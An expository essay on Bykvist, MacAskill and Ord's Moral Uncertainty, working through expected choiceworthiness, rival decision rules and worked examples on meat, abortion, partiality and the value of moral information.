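# Krister Bykvist and coauthors on practical ethics and the value of moral information

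## What do Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord say about acting when unsure what is right?

A person is morally uncertain when she knows all the relevant non-moral facts but does not know what she morally ought to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) introduce the idea with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows what the nets would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether eating out is permissible. The book is about how someone in her position should choose.

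William MacAskill and Toby Ord are Oxford philosophers. Krister Bykvist, now professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm, taught at Oxford until 2013 and co-supervised MacAskill's doctoral thesis. Most of the book draws partly on that thesis: the opening of chapter 1, chapters 2 to 6, and the two practical chapters, 8 and 9. Many passages in the thesis cited unpublished work by Ord. Chapter 8 also closely resembles an earlier article, which MacAskill published in *Utilitas* in 2019. The replies to objections in chapter 1 draw on Bykvist's earlier papers. Two more of his papers, written with Jonas Olson, became chapter 7, on whether philosophers who deny that moral judgements are beliefs can make sense of moral uncertainty.

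### The rule and its vocabulary

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who divides her credence among several moral theories. A "theory" can be a complete system such as utilitarianism or a single contested claim, for instance that killing is no worse than letting die. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given theory. An intertheoretic comparison is a judgement of how much is at stake on one theory relative to another. They call an option "appropriate" if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and credences would not prefer any alternative to it. An appropriate act can be wrong, because the person may have little credence in the true theory.

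Their central rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. It applies when the theories supply at least roughly numerical choiceworthiness and the numbers are comparable across theories. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is then

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

where p₁ is the person's credence in theory 1 and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on theory 1. The appropriate option is the one with the highest total.

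Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord describe Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a disability, at 50 units of welfare, and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it all, she recovers fully, at 100 units, and Anne dies. If Susan splits the drug, both survive with 49 units each. Susan is certain that welfare adds up across individuals. She has 50% credence that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 50% that it counts as much as a human's.

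| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (credence 0.5) | Chimpanzee welfare counts equally (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting comes out best by a wide margin, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong. She is certain because on each theory some other option is slightly better. With these figures, splitting remains best as long as her credence in equal value is between about 2% and 96%. But this example is easier than most because both theories give a unit of Anne's welfare the same weight, which determines how their values compare.

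Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord defend this rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where maximizing expected value is the standard approach. They see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Even if moral truths are necessary, it can make sense to speak of a 30% chance that utilitarianism is true, since we also assign probabilities to necessary truths in arithmetic. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. They also give the example of Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a factual matter) or what personhood requires (a moral one). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have reason to spend a good deal on finding out which kind she had before choosing her dinner, which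 they reasonably find bizarre.

The analogy with factual uncertainty has two limits. First, it makes the right treatment of moral uncertainty depend on the right treatment of factual uncertainty. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord accept this, and would adopt a risk-averse rule for moral uncertainty if one turned out to be correct for factual uncertainty. Second, it assumes a common scale of stakes, which is often missing. Where theories only rank the options, they borrow the Borda Rule from voting theory, scoring each option by its place in each theory's ranking and weighting the scores by credence. Where theories supply quantities but share no scale, they use "variance voting", which rescales each theory's numbers so that all have the same variance and then takes the expectation.

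Bykvist had already separated the right from the reasonable in a paper of his own, *Evaluative uncertainty, environmental ethics, and consequentialism* (2013). He considers people who value both human and animal lives but cannot say how the two compare, or who take the risk of human extinction seriously without knowing how bad extinction would be. He argues against Michael Zimmerman, who makes the rightness of an act depend partly on the evidence for rival valuations of its outcomes. According to Peterson (2014), in *Consequentialism and Environmental Ethics*, a review of the volume containing the paper, Bykvist objects that how things actually go makes an act right or wrong, whatever the evidence was. He would keep traditional consequentialism as it is and, as the volume's editors Hiller and Kahn put it in their *Introduction*, distinguish what is morally right from what is rational. On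 this view, a consequentialist who is unsure how much a dolphin matters need not revise her theory of right action, because her uncertainty bears on what it is rational for her to do.

### The argument from moral risk

Philosophers had drawn practical conclusions from this sort of reasoning well before the book appeared, and chapter 8 opens with their argument. It begins with a case of factual risk. Julia is late for work and is considering speeding round a blind corner. She thinks it unlikely that anyone is crossing the road, but if someone is, she will injure them severely. In *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, Bykvist illustrates the case with a 0.2 chance that a pedestrian is there. Speeding is worth −20 if someone is there and 15 if nobody is, while driving slowly is worth 10 either way. Speeding then has an expected value of (0.2 × −20) + (0.8 × 15) = 8, against 10 for driving slowly.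 Julia should slow down, even though speeding would probably have turned out better. On these figures, driving slowly has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds one in seven.

The same reasoning applies when the uncertainty is about morality rather than about a pedestrian. Harry is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish, and he thinks it pretty unlikely that animals matter morally. If they do matter and he eats the meat, he commits a grave wrong. If they don't and he eats the vegetarian dish, he only enjoys his dinner less. Let p be his credence that animals matter, W the gravity of the wrong and c the lost enjoyment. The vegetarian dish is the better choice whenever p × W is greater than (1 − p) × c. At a credence of 10%, the wrong must weigh more than nine times as much as the lost enjoyment, which is an easy condition to meet if eating meat is a grave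 wrong at all. At 1%, it must weigh more than 99 times as much.

In a review of the book, *William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Moral Uncertainty*, Rosenqvist (2024) explains how the argument gets from Julia's case to Harry's. His neighbours wanted to kill some rats that they were certain had no moral standing. Suppose they were only 99.9% certain. They were considerate people who would never have laid poison if it had a small risk of killing a child. Yet killing a creature that has a 0.1% chance of having moral standing seems just as problematic as an act with a 0.1% risk of killing a creature that does have it.

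Isobel's case has higher stakes on both sides. She is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks it pretty unlikely that a fetus of that age has a right to life. If it does, an abortion is a very serious wrong. If she has the child and gives it up for adoption, she avoids that risk but bears the considerable burdens of pregnancy, childbirth and separation. In the terms of Harry's case, c is now large, but W is larger. So unless Isobel is extremely confident that the fetus has no such right, adoption seems to be the appropriate choice.

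Some earlier writers put the argument more simply, as one of dominance. They reasoned that vegetarian food is certainly permissible and meat might not be, so there is no reason to take the risk. MacAskill and colleagues accept this reasoning for a diner who would enjoy both dishes equally, but point out that real choices are almost never like this. Enjoyment is itself a reason, and someone who thinks that animals do not matter has most reason, all things considered, to eat what she likes. So the argument has to rest on weighing stakes against credences, not just on one option being safe.

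Ted Lockhart, whose *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) was the first modern book on the subject, used this kind of reasoning to conclude that in the vast majority of cases the reasonable choice is not to have an abortion, and that much of the philosophical debate about abortion was therefore unnecessary for practical purposes. Dan Moller, writing in 2011, was more guarded, saying that the argument gives most people a moral reason to avoid abortion, "probably not a weak one". Others treated such conclusions as a reason to doubt the method. Brian Weatherson, reviewing Lockhart, thought the implications so striking that readers might take them to refute it. Alexander Guerrero, who defends caution about killing when one is unsure of a creature's moral status, declined to define that caution as maximizing expected moral value, in part because of cases like abortion. Both camps assumed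 that the method yields these verdicts, an assumption that Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord attack in chapter 8.

### Following the likeliest theory

The argument from risk fails if people should simply act on the moral theory they find most likely. Harry thinks that animals probably do not matter, so on this approach he may order the steak. Edward Gracely proposed the approach in 1996, and it is now called My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman argue in *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) that it prescribes consistent choices over time and needs no intertheoretic comparisons. The second advantage is a serious one because such comparisons are hard to make.

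MacAskill and colleagues first object that My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory on which an act is permissible and refraining is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which the same act is gravely wrong and refraining is permissible. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go ahead, which looks reckless in the same way as Julia's speeding.

They think a less obvious problem, about how to count theories, is more fundamental. Sophie must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing and 60% in utilitarianism, which permits it, so her favourite theory permits it. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two subtly different versions, and she gives each 30%. Her favourite theory is now the non-consequentialist one, so she must refrain, even though the new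 distinction has no bearing on her case.

Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as versions of one theory only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This criterion removes the arbitrariness but has a serious drawback. Tracy, for example, has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Even when all 98 versions conflict with what utilitarianism requires, she must follow utilitarianism. Choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible would avoid the counting problem. But that proposal, My Favourite Option, ignores the stakes just as the original does, and it would forbid Susan to split the drug.

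Gustafsson has since changed his mind. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), he argued that in some cases the view prescribes a series of choices that has lower expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the person has any credence. This is a serious problem for the main rival to MacAskill and colleagues' approach, but it also affects other methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons. Gustafsson counts the Borda Rule and variance normalization among these methods, and MacAskill and colleagues rely on both for cases where theories are not comparable.

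### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

A more radical objection is that a person's doubts about morality do not affect what she ought to do. On this view, whether Harry may eat meat depends on whether animals matter, not on what he believes or how sure he is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism and names Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among its defenders.

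The basic reply from Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord is that "ought" has more than one sense, and they use Susan's case as evidence. She concludes that she ought to split the drug, while knowing that splitting is wrong on both theories she takes seriously. If "ought" had only one sense, her conclusion would contradict both theories and she would have to revise her credences, which she plainly need not do. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord propose to explain the additional sense in terms of rationality. A conscientious person wants to do right and minds grave wrongs more than minor ones. Given those preferences and her credences, some choices are rational for her and others are not.

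Weatherson finds the motive itself suspect. He argues that good people care about the needy and about keeping their promises, and that there is something fetishistic about caring for rightness as such. MacAskill and colleagues answer that one can care about both, and that an agent who didn't care whether her acts were right would be deficient too. Weatherson concedes that a decent person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can be unsure how to weigh such considerations against one another, so the question of how to act under uncertainty still arises without any mention of rightness.

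Harman worries that if moral beliefs settled what people ought to do, a sincere conviction that an atrocity was right would seem to excuse it. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord agree that certainty alone excuses nothing, and give Hitler as the obvious case. Susan has an excuse because she did her best to find out what was right and then avoided the risk of a grave wrong.

Externalists can also raise a regress objection. Someone who is unsure about morality may also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, then unsure how to handle that, and so on without end. Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord reply that people's doubts stop after a few levels. They add that any theory must at some point impose a requirement on people who doubt it, and that even "deal with uncertainty as you see fit" does so. They admit that their sketch of a theory for higher levels of uncertainty has gaps.

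The hardest case for Bykvist, MacAskill and Ord may be Huckleberry Finn, who helps his enslaved friend escape out of compassion while convinced that he is doing wrong. Huck does badly by their standard of "appropriate" choice. They say we can fault him for acting against his beliefs and still admire how well his concerns track what matters. This fairly answers the charge that the whole subject is empty. It also means that an appropriate choice can be terrible if the credences behind it are bad enough, which is one reason to ask, as they do in chapter 9, how much it would be worth paying to improve those credences.

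## Does moral uncertainty settle what to do about meat, abortion and partiality?

In chapter 8, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord complicate the argument from moral risk. They think that moral uncertainty bears on far more practical questions than earlier writers had noticed, but that the answers depend on how much credence the rival moral views deserve and how their stakes compare. To keep the problem manageable, they assume that each theory a person takes seriously ranks all her options, specifies how far apart they are in value, and shares a scale with the other theories. They also assume that she has no tiny credence in a theory with enormous stakes.

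That last assumption sets aside a serious difficulty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone with one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism, who could tell a lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. Suppose honesty is worth 10 and lying −100 on the Kantian view, and 1 and 2 on the utilitarian one. Honesty then has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying −32, so she should tell the truth. That looks sensible, but by the same arithmetic a theory with high enough stakes would decide every choice, even if she had almost no credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the equivalent problem for factual gambles will solve this one. Baker doubts it, because one popular solution limits how valuable any outcome can be for a person, and someone who is unsure about morality cannot impose that limit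 on the theories she is unsure about. The chapter's own argument for eating beef relies on total utilitarianism, which has no such limit, since each extra happy life adds as much value as the one before.

### Where all the risk lies on one side

Suppose a woman is confident that her brother's welfare matters exactly as much as a stranger's. She should still have some credence that it matters more, because she might be wrong to dismiss the idea that family ties create special reasons. She should have almost no credence that it matters less. Her brother's welfare therefore gets some extra weight, though less than if she were sure that family comes first. If she can give the same benefit to either of them, she should give it to him.

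The argument works for benefits she is free to hand out as she likes. But if she sits on a hiring panel and her brother applies, many moral views forbid her to favour him, so she risks acting wrongly whether or not she does.

MacAskill and colleagues argue in the same way that benefits to badly off people deserve extra weight, since some views give priority to the worse-off and no reasonable view gives it to the better-off. They likewise argue that relieving suffering deserves more weight, relative to promoting happiness, than a utilitarian would give it. The case for giving to the poor is closer to the example of Julia's blind corner. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that failing to donate is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. Someone with even moderate credence in that view risks doing something gravely wrong if she keeps her money, but risks only a moderate personal cost if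 she gives much of it away. She may also have some credence that letting people die is as bad as killing them, which is a second reason to donate.

Each of these arguments shows which way to adjust but not by how much. The direction is enough when only one consideration applies. But if the brother is comfortable and the stranger destitute, the extra weight for family favors the brother, while the extra weight for the worse-off favors the stranger. MacAskill and colleagues call such complications interaction effects and think they undermine the standard arguments about meat and abortion.

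### Meat and the animals it brings into existence

MacAskill and colleagues find a moral reason to eat meat in population ethics, which concerns the value of creating new lives. Vegetarianism had seemed the easiest case because hardly anyone thought there was such a reason. On the total view, adding a life is good whenever that life has positive welfare. On a critical-level view, it is good only if the welfare exceeds some positive threshold. Someone unsure which view is right should use an expected threshold between the two. For example, if she has half her credence in the total view and half in a critical level of 8, her threshold would be 4, and creating a being with a welfare of 6 would be good in expectation.

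When a shopper buys beef, she adds to demand, and farmers respond by breeding more cattle. If those cattle have lives above the threshold, buying beef does some good, and a total utilitarian may have to regard refusing to buy it as wrong. Non-consequentialists can still object that she is complicit in the killing, even though she doesn't do it herself. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, the forerunner of the chapter, cites Christopher Kutz's principle that people are accountable for the wrongs they commit together, whatever difference each of them makes. So a diner who finds the total view very plausible might have most reason to eat beef and lamb, while one who worries more about complicity might have most reason to avoid them.

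The argument depends on how happy the animals are. MacAskill and colleagues, citing the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, say that cows, sheep, humanely raised chickens and pigs seem to have moderately happy lives. Knutsson (2013) reproduces Norwood's scores, on a scale from −10 to 10, along with emails in which Norwood explains them. Beef cattle score 6 and conventionally raised meat chickens 3. Pigs score 4 if they have shelter and pasture but −2 on conventional farms, and caged laying hens score −8. Norwood told Knutsson that the scores were "little more than judgment calls" and that slaughter hardly affected them because it is over quickly. Tomasik (2009) reviewed a draft of Norwood's book in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* and called Norwood's assessments "far too optimistic".

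Even if the scores are right, they describe how good an animal's life feels, whereas the critical level applies to the welfare of a whole lifetime. Meat chickens live for only about four to ten weeks, so a critical level high enough to exclude human lives that are barely worth living would probably exclude a chicken's life too, however pleasant. The case for creating chickens therefore depends almost entirely on the total view.

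An older objection is that this reasoning would excuse far too much. Henry Salt, an early animal advocate, pointed out that slave-breeders had used the same argument. The philosopher Abelard Podgorski has tried to answer Salt, and *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (Heikkinen 2025) reconstructs and criticizes his answer. Podgorski grants that animals have the same moral status as humans and that killing harms them. He argues that a farmer wrongs his animals, because he could have bred them and then treated them better, whereas a diner can only affect whether future animals exist. On his view, if those animals' lives are worth living, they have no complaint against her.

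Heikkinen replies that this excuse applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A dairy cow usually lives long enough for demand for milk to affect her, since farmers respond to it by making her pregnant again, so milk would be harder to justify than meat. Heikkinen also imagines children bred for their kidneys, who live in a kindergarten, suffer from painful diseases and die at seven without anyone killing them. Their lives are worth living and they would not otherwise exist, so on Podgorski's reasoning nobody wrongs them, which Heikkinen finds absurd. *Contingent Existence, Worthwhile Lives, and Humane Animal Slaughter* quotes a related point by Jeff McMahan, that giving an animal its life does not entitle anyone to take it, because otherwise parents would be entitled to kill their children.

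These cases weaken the claim that an animal's good life excuses what people do to the animal. But the argument in chapter 8 requires only some credence that adding good lives makes the world better. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord show that as more lives are at stake, maximizing expected value increasingly favours the total and critical-level views, even for someone who finds them unlikely. So a diner can't dismiss the argument just by doubting the total view.

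A better reply, which Heikkinen takes from Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan, is that although more happy lives would be good, buying meat is very unlikely to be the most effective way to turn resources into welfare. A total utilitarian who can choose only between beef and tofu may have to choose beef, but she probably shouldn't if she could instead eat tofu and spend money on something that does more good.

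MacAskill and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning against vegetarianism. A restricted diet takes time and money that could help the global poor. In 2016 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that doing as much good as saving a life cost about $3,200, which is what an extra $1.53 a week comes to over forty years. A vegetarian diet is often cheaper than an ordinary one, but it cannot be cheaper than eating whatever costs least, which would presumably sometimes include meat. The arithmetic is correct, but it matters only for someone who would donate the savings and has no easier way of finding $1.53 a week.

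MacAskill and colleagues think the argument from risk is basically right about factory-farmed chicken. Almost everyone would agree that it is bad to create animals whose lives are not worth living. But they say one must still assume that views on which these chickens have bad lives are significantly more plausible than views on which they don't. That assumption is more open to dispute than they suggest, since Norwood, whose work they cite, gave conventional meat chickens a score of 3. Based on his scores, eggs from caged hens would have been a safer example.

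### Abortion and the cost of the safe option

Isobel's choice also looks less one-sided when other moral views are considered. MacAskill and colleagues list several on which having the child would be wrong. The child's life might fall below a critical level of wellbeing. People who think the world is overpopulated, or who worry about an additional person's effect on the environment and animals, see a reason against having the child, and anti-natalists think that creating a person is almost always wrong. Carrying a child to term also takes time and money, and someone who thinks abortion is permissible and accepts Singer's view of giving might think that Isobel ought to end the pregnancy and use those resources to help others. On the total view, by contrast, the child's future happiness is a reason to continue the pregnancy, but it would be an equally strong reason for a couple to conceive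 in the first place.

MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Isobel cannot treat adoption as the safe option until she has decided how seriously to take all these views. They do not conclude that abortion is appropriate. This is a good objection to Lockhart's hope of bypassing the philosophical debate. It has less force against Moller, who also said, in *Abortion and moral risk* (2011), that conservatives are wrong to think the risk rules out abortion in general.

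### Two ways to put theories on one scale

Even someone who knew their exact credences would have to decide how to compare the moral views they are unsure about. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of animal welfare counts for one ten-thousandth as much as a unit of human welfare, and that Harry has some credence that the two count equally. If they do, either animals matter 10,000 times more than he thought (the upward reading) or humans matter 10,000 times less (the downward reading). In an earlier chapter, MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who believes that humans matter more than animals because they are rational as well as sentient. He might come to think that animals are also rational in the relevant way, which would raise the moral weight of animals, or that rationality adds nothing, which would lower that of humans. MacAskill and colleagues consider both readings legitimate.

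In their deliberately simple example, Harry's pleasure from the meal is worth 0.01 units if he eats chicken and 0.001 if he eats vegetarian, while the reason against eating chicken has a weight of one unit. The following figures come from multiplying the pleasure by the value of human welfare and the reason against by the value of animal welfare.

| | Ordinary morality | Equality, upward reading | Equality, downward reading |
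|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of human welfare | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| One unit of animal welfare | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

Harry's break-even credences can be calculated from MacAskill and colleagues' figures, though they do not do this themselves. Let p be his credence in equality. On the upward reading, chicken has an expected choiceworthiness of 99(1 − p) − 9,900p and the vegetarian dish has 10, so he should eat vegetarian if p exceeds 89/9,999, or about 0.9%. On the downward reading, chicken has 99(1 − p) − 0.99p and the vegetarian dish has 10(1 − p) + 0.001p, so he should eat vegetarian only if p exceeds about 98.9%. If Harry were 90% sure that animals and humans matter equally, he should therefore refuse the chicken on the upward reading and eat it on the downward one, even though eating it is wrong on both readings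 if equality is true.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described the same problem in 2018 when comparing charities for chickens with charities for humans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. If we hold the value of a human fixed, a chicken's expected value is 0.5% of a human's, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans. If we hold the value of a chicken fixed, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so humans take priority.

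In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules (2024) argues for holding the value of humans fixed. People know from their own experience how bad suffering is, and learning that chickens suffer similarly does not make human suffering matter less. In the same way, someone who valued water and discovered that ice is water would learn that the world contained more of what she valued. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) defends the same approach for research that estimates how much pleasure and pain different species can feel. A pricked finger hurts just as much whichever theory of animal minds is correct. But Shiller relies on a single moral theory, hedonism, and does not assume that humans have the same value on every moral theory.

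Which reading Harry should use therefore depends on what he is unsure about. If he is unsure how much chickens feel, he should use the upward reading, and on the figures above a credence of about 1% is enough for him to give up chicken. If he knows what they feel but is unsure whether being human adds moral importance, the downward reading remains possible. But it would commit him to thinking that, if animals are the equals of humans, human agony matters 10,000 times less than he had supposed, and few people who come to care about animals believe anything close to that.

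Harry could also divide his credence between the two readings. In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the upward reading, which has higher stakes, might then still decide the matter. They find this plausible to some extent, but suspect fanaticism if his credence in that reading is very small. On their own figures, if Harry has 10% credence in equality, he should eat vegetarian as long as at least about a twelfth of that, or 0.8% of his total credence, goes to the upward reading. The exact share depends on invented numbers, but 0.8% is hardly small enough to raise the usual worry about fanaticism, so the case against chicken survives this objection fairly well.

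Isobel's case depends on how killing compares with letting die. Suppose that on ordinary morality killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die, and that she has 10% credence that the two are equally bad. If equality raises letting die to the level of killing, letting one stranger die has an expected badness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9. If it lowers killing to the level of letting die, letting a stranger die stays at 1. Suppose she also has an independent 10% credence that the fetus has a right to life. An abortion then has an expected badness of 100 in the first case and about 90 in the second. These credences are illustrative, but in the first case letting a stranger die is slightly worse than an abortion. This shows why MacAskill and colleagues say that the biggest moral consideration for Isobel could be the cost of having the child, if the money could save someone else. As with Harry's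 diet, this assumes that the money would really go to charity.

These calculations require theories with finite stakes, and some views about killing don't have finite stakes. An absolutist thinks that killing an innocent person is forbidden whatever the consequences, and it is hard to multiply an absolute prohibition by a probability. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney proposes a test that avoids this problem. A person should reject an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach at least one level. In the simplest case, where the alternative is certainly permissible, this rules out the risky option only if the person's credence that it breaks an absolute rule is at least 50%. Isobel thinks it pretty unlikely that the fetus has a right to life, so if she were an absolutist about killing, Tarsney's test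 would not forbid her to have an abortion.

The argument for partiality holds up better than the other two, because no choice of scale can reverse it. To use illustrative figures again, suppose someone has 90% credence that family and strangers count equally and 10% that family counts 100 times as much. If the partial view raises family's weight and leaves strangers' unchanged, family has an expected weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, against 1 for strangers. If it lowers strangers' weight instead, strangers have an expected weight of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, against 1 for family, so family counts for about 1.11 times as much. Either way, she should help her brother before a single stranger. But if she could give the same benefit to five strangers, she should choose her brother if the partial view raises family's weight and the strangers if it lowers theirs. Money usually does much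 more good among the global poor than among relatives in a rich country, so many of her real choices will depend on the scale in this way.

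## How much is it worth paying to learn more about ethics?

The verdicts of chapter 8 depend on credences that most people have never examined. Someone who has thought for ten minutes about whether animals matter may use that judgment to decide what to eat or, if she runs a foundation, how to spend several million dollars. In chapter 9, MacAskill and colleagues ask how much it would be worth to think harder before deciding. They take a method that decision analysts use to estimate the value of information about the world, such as a weather forecast, and apply it to ethics. As far as they know, nobody had done this before.

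They call what she would be buying moral information, which is anything that should change a person's credence in at least one fundamental moral claim once she has it. It can be an argument, an experience, an intuition or knowledge of a moral fact. They keep the definition broad to avoid taking sides on what moral facts are or how people know them. But because the definition says "should", it excludes propaganda that changes someone's moral views without giving her any reason to change them.

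### The price of a forecast

Jonny has fifty ice creams and makes $1 on each one he sells. He can rent a stall by the beach for $10. He will sell them all if the sun shines and none if it rains, and he thinks each equally likely. Renting the stall has an expected value of (0.5 × $40) + (0.5 × −$10) = $15, and staying at home is worth nothing, so he should rent. With a perfect forecast, he would rent only if it was going to be sunny, which raises the expected value to (0.5 × $40) + (0.5 × $0) = $20. The difference, $5, is the most he should pay for the forecast.

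Unlike perfect information, which settles a question for certain, imperfect information only shifts one's credences. Suppose the forecaster is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather. A forecast of sun then leaves Jonny 90% confident of sun, and renting is worth (0.9 × $40) + (0.1 × −$10) = $35. He expects to hear that forecast half the time, and otherwise he stays at home, so his prospects are worth $17.50. The forecast is therefore worth $2.50, half as much as a perfect one.

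MacAskill and colleagues use the same calculation for moral information, with choiceworthiness in place of dollars:

Value of I = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × max EC(A | Iⱼ) − max EC(A)

Here I₁, I₂ and so on are the possible findings of an inquiry I, and C(Iⱼ) is the person's credence that she will reach finding Iⱼ. The term max EC(A | Iⱼ) is the expected choiceworthiness of her best option once she has that finding, and max EC(A) is the expected choiceworthiness of her best option now. The formula is for someone perfectly rational who always does what she judges best. It has the same problems as expected choiceworthiness itself. For example, Makins (2025) points out in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that views like the Ten Commandments don't provide the numbers needed to calculate it.

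On this formula, information that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. The forecast would be useless to Jonny if he could sell forty ice creams even in the rain, because he would rent the stall anyway, or if he were too lazy ever to rent it. Peace of mind may also have value, but MacAskill and colleagues leave it out. The value of information rises with the stakes, so if all the sums were ten times larger, the perfect forecast would be worth $50. Its price is a separate matter, and Jonny may get the forecast for less than it is worth, for example by looking up the weather for free.

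### Malaria nets or hens

The head of a large foundation has $10 million to give away. She can fund malaria nets, which she expects to provide one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, for every $100. Or she can fund campaigns against caged egg farming, where she expects every $100 to keep 3,800 hens out of cages for their lives of about a year. She is certain of consequentialism, and certain that a human QALY is worth the same whether or not hens matter. This settles the question of scale that made Harry's dinner difficult. She is 99% sure that freeing hens from cages has no moral value, and has 1% credence that freeing one hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY.

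Spending the $10 million on nets provides 100,000 QALYs. Spending it on the campaigns helps 380 million hens, which is worth 3.8 million QALYs if hens matter and nothing if they don't. The expected value of the campaigns is 38,000 QALYs, so she should fund the nets.

Now suppose that she could find out for certain whether hens matter. There is a 99% chance that she would learn that they don't and fund the nets as planned, and a 1% chance that she would learn that they do, switch to the campaigns and do 3.7 million QALYs' worth of additional good. The information is therefore worth 37,000 QALYs. Since a QALY costs her $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the grant. If her budget is fixed, the money has to come out of the grant. Each dollar she gives after learning the answer does 1.37 times as much good in expectation, so she breaks even if she spends 27%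 of the budget on the answer and gives away the rest.

MacAskill and colleagues invented the credences, but they took the costs from real estimates and think that the leaders of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker, could once have held roughly these views. They do not vary the credence that hens matter, but doing so shows that moral information is worth a lot when a decision is close, and that a person can be very unsure about ethics without facing a close decision. On these figures, the nets and the campaigns tie when her credence is about 2.6%, and a perfect answer would then be worth nearly half of a fixed budget. If her credence were 50%, she should spend less than 3% of the budget on finding out. She would already be funding the campaigns, which would do nineteen times as much expected good as the nets, and an answer could at most return her to the nets and their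 100,000 QALYs.

### How reliable philosophy would have to be

Nobody can sell her certainty about hens. What she can do is read the philosophical literature and see which side the arguments favour. Let r be the chance that the majority of philosophers are right, whichever way the truth lies. Her reading pays off if hens matter and the philosophers say so, which has a probability of 0.01r and gains 3.7 million QALYs. It does harm if hens don't matter and the philosophers say that they do, which has a probability of 0.99(1 − r) and wastes the 100,000 QALYs that the nets would have provided. In thousands of QALYs, the value of the reading is therefore

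37r − 99(1 − r) = 136r − 99

This is positive only if r is above 99/136, or about 0.73. Below that, even a verdict in favour of hens would leave her credence too low for her to change the grant, so the reading is worth nothing.

| Reliability of philosophy | Value from the formula (QALYs) | Value given by MacAskill and colleagues (QALYs) | Share of a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 | 37,000 | 27% |
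| 90% | 23,400 | 23,263 | 19% |
| 75% | 3,000 | 2,989 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The small differences come from rounding. The book gives the share at 90% as 18.5%, but it should be about 19% based on the book's own figures.

At 90% reliability, eleven out of every twelve verdicts in favour of hens would be wrong. She should still act on such a verdict, because acting on a correct one gains 37 times as much as acting on a wrong one wastes. But the inquiry's value falls by $136,000 for each percentage point of reliability lost, from over $2 million at 90% to nothing at 72%.

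The type of error also matters. MacAskill and colleagues assume for simplicity that philosophers are as likely to see a wrong where there is none as to miss a real one, though they leave open which mistake is more common. False alarms are much worse for the foundation than missed wrongs. Reading philosophers would be worth nothing if they never missed a real wrong but raised a false alarm 40% of the time. It would be worth $1.85 million if they missed half of all real wrongs but never raised a false alarm.

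The value of r is hard to know. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a cruder estimate, based on how likely you are to change your view, with good reason, after a given period of study, and how much better your choice would then be. People who have studied ethics can estimate this likelihood from how often they changed their minds, and others can use those people's experience. Christian Tarsney objected that such changes may only show that people are overconfident and move too far towards each new argument. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this happens, but reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

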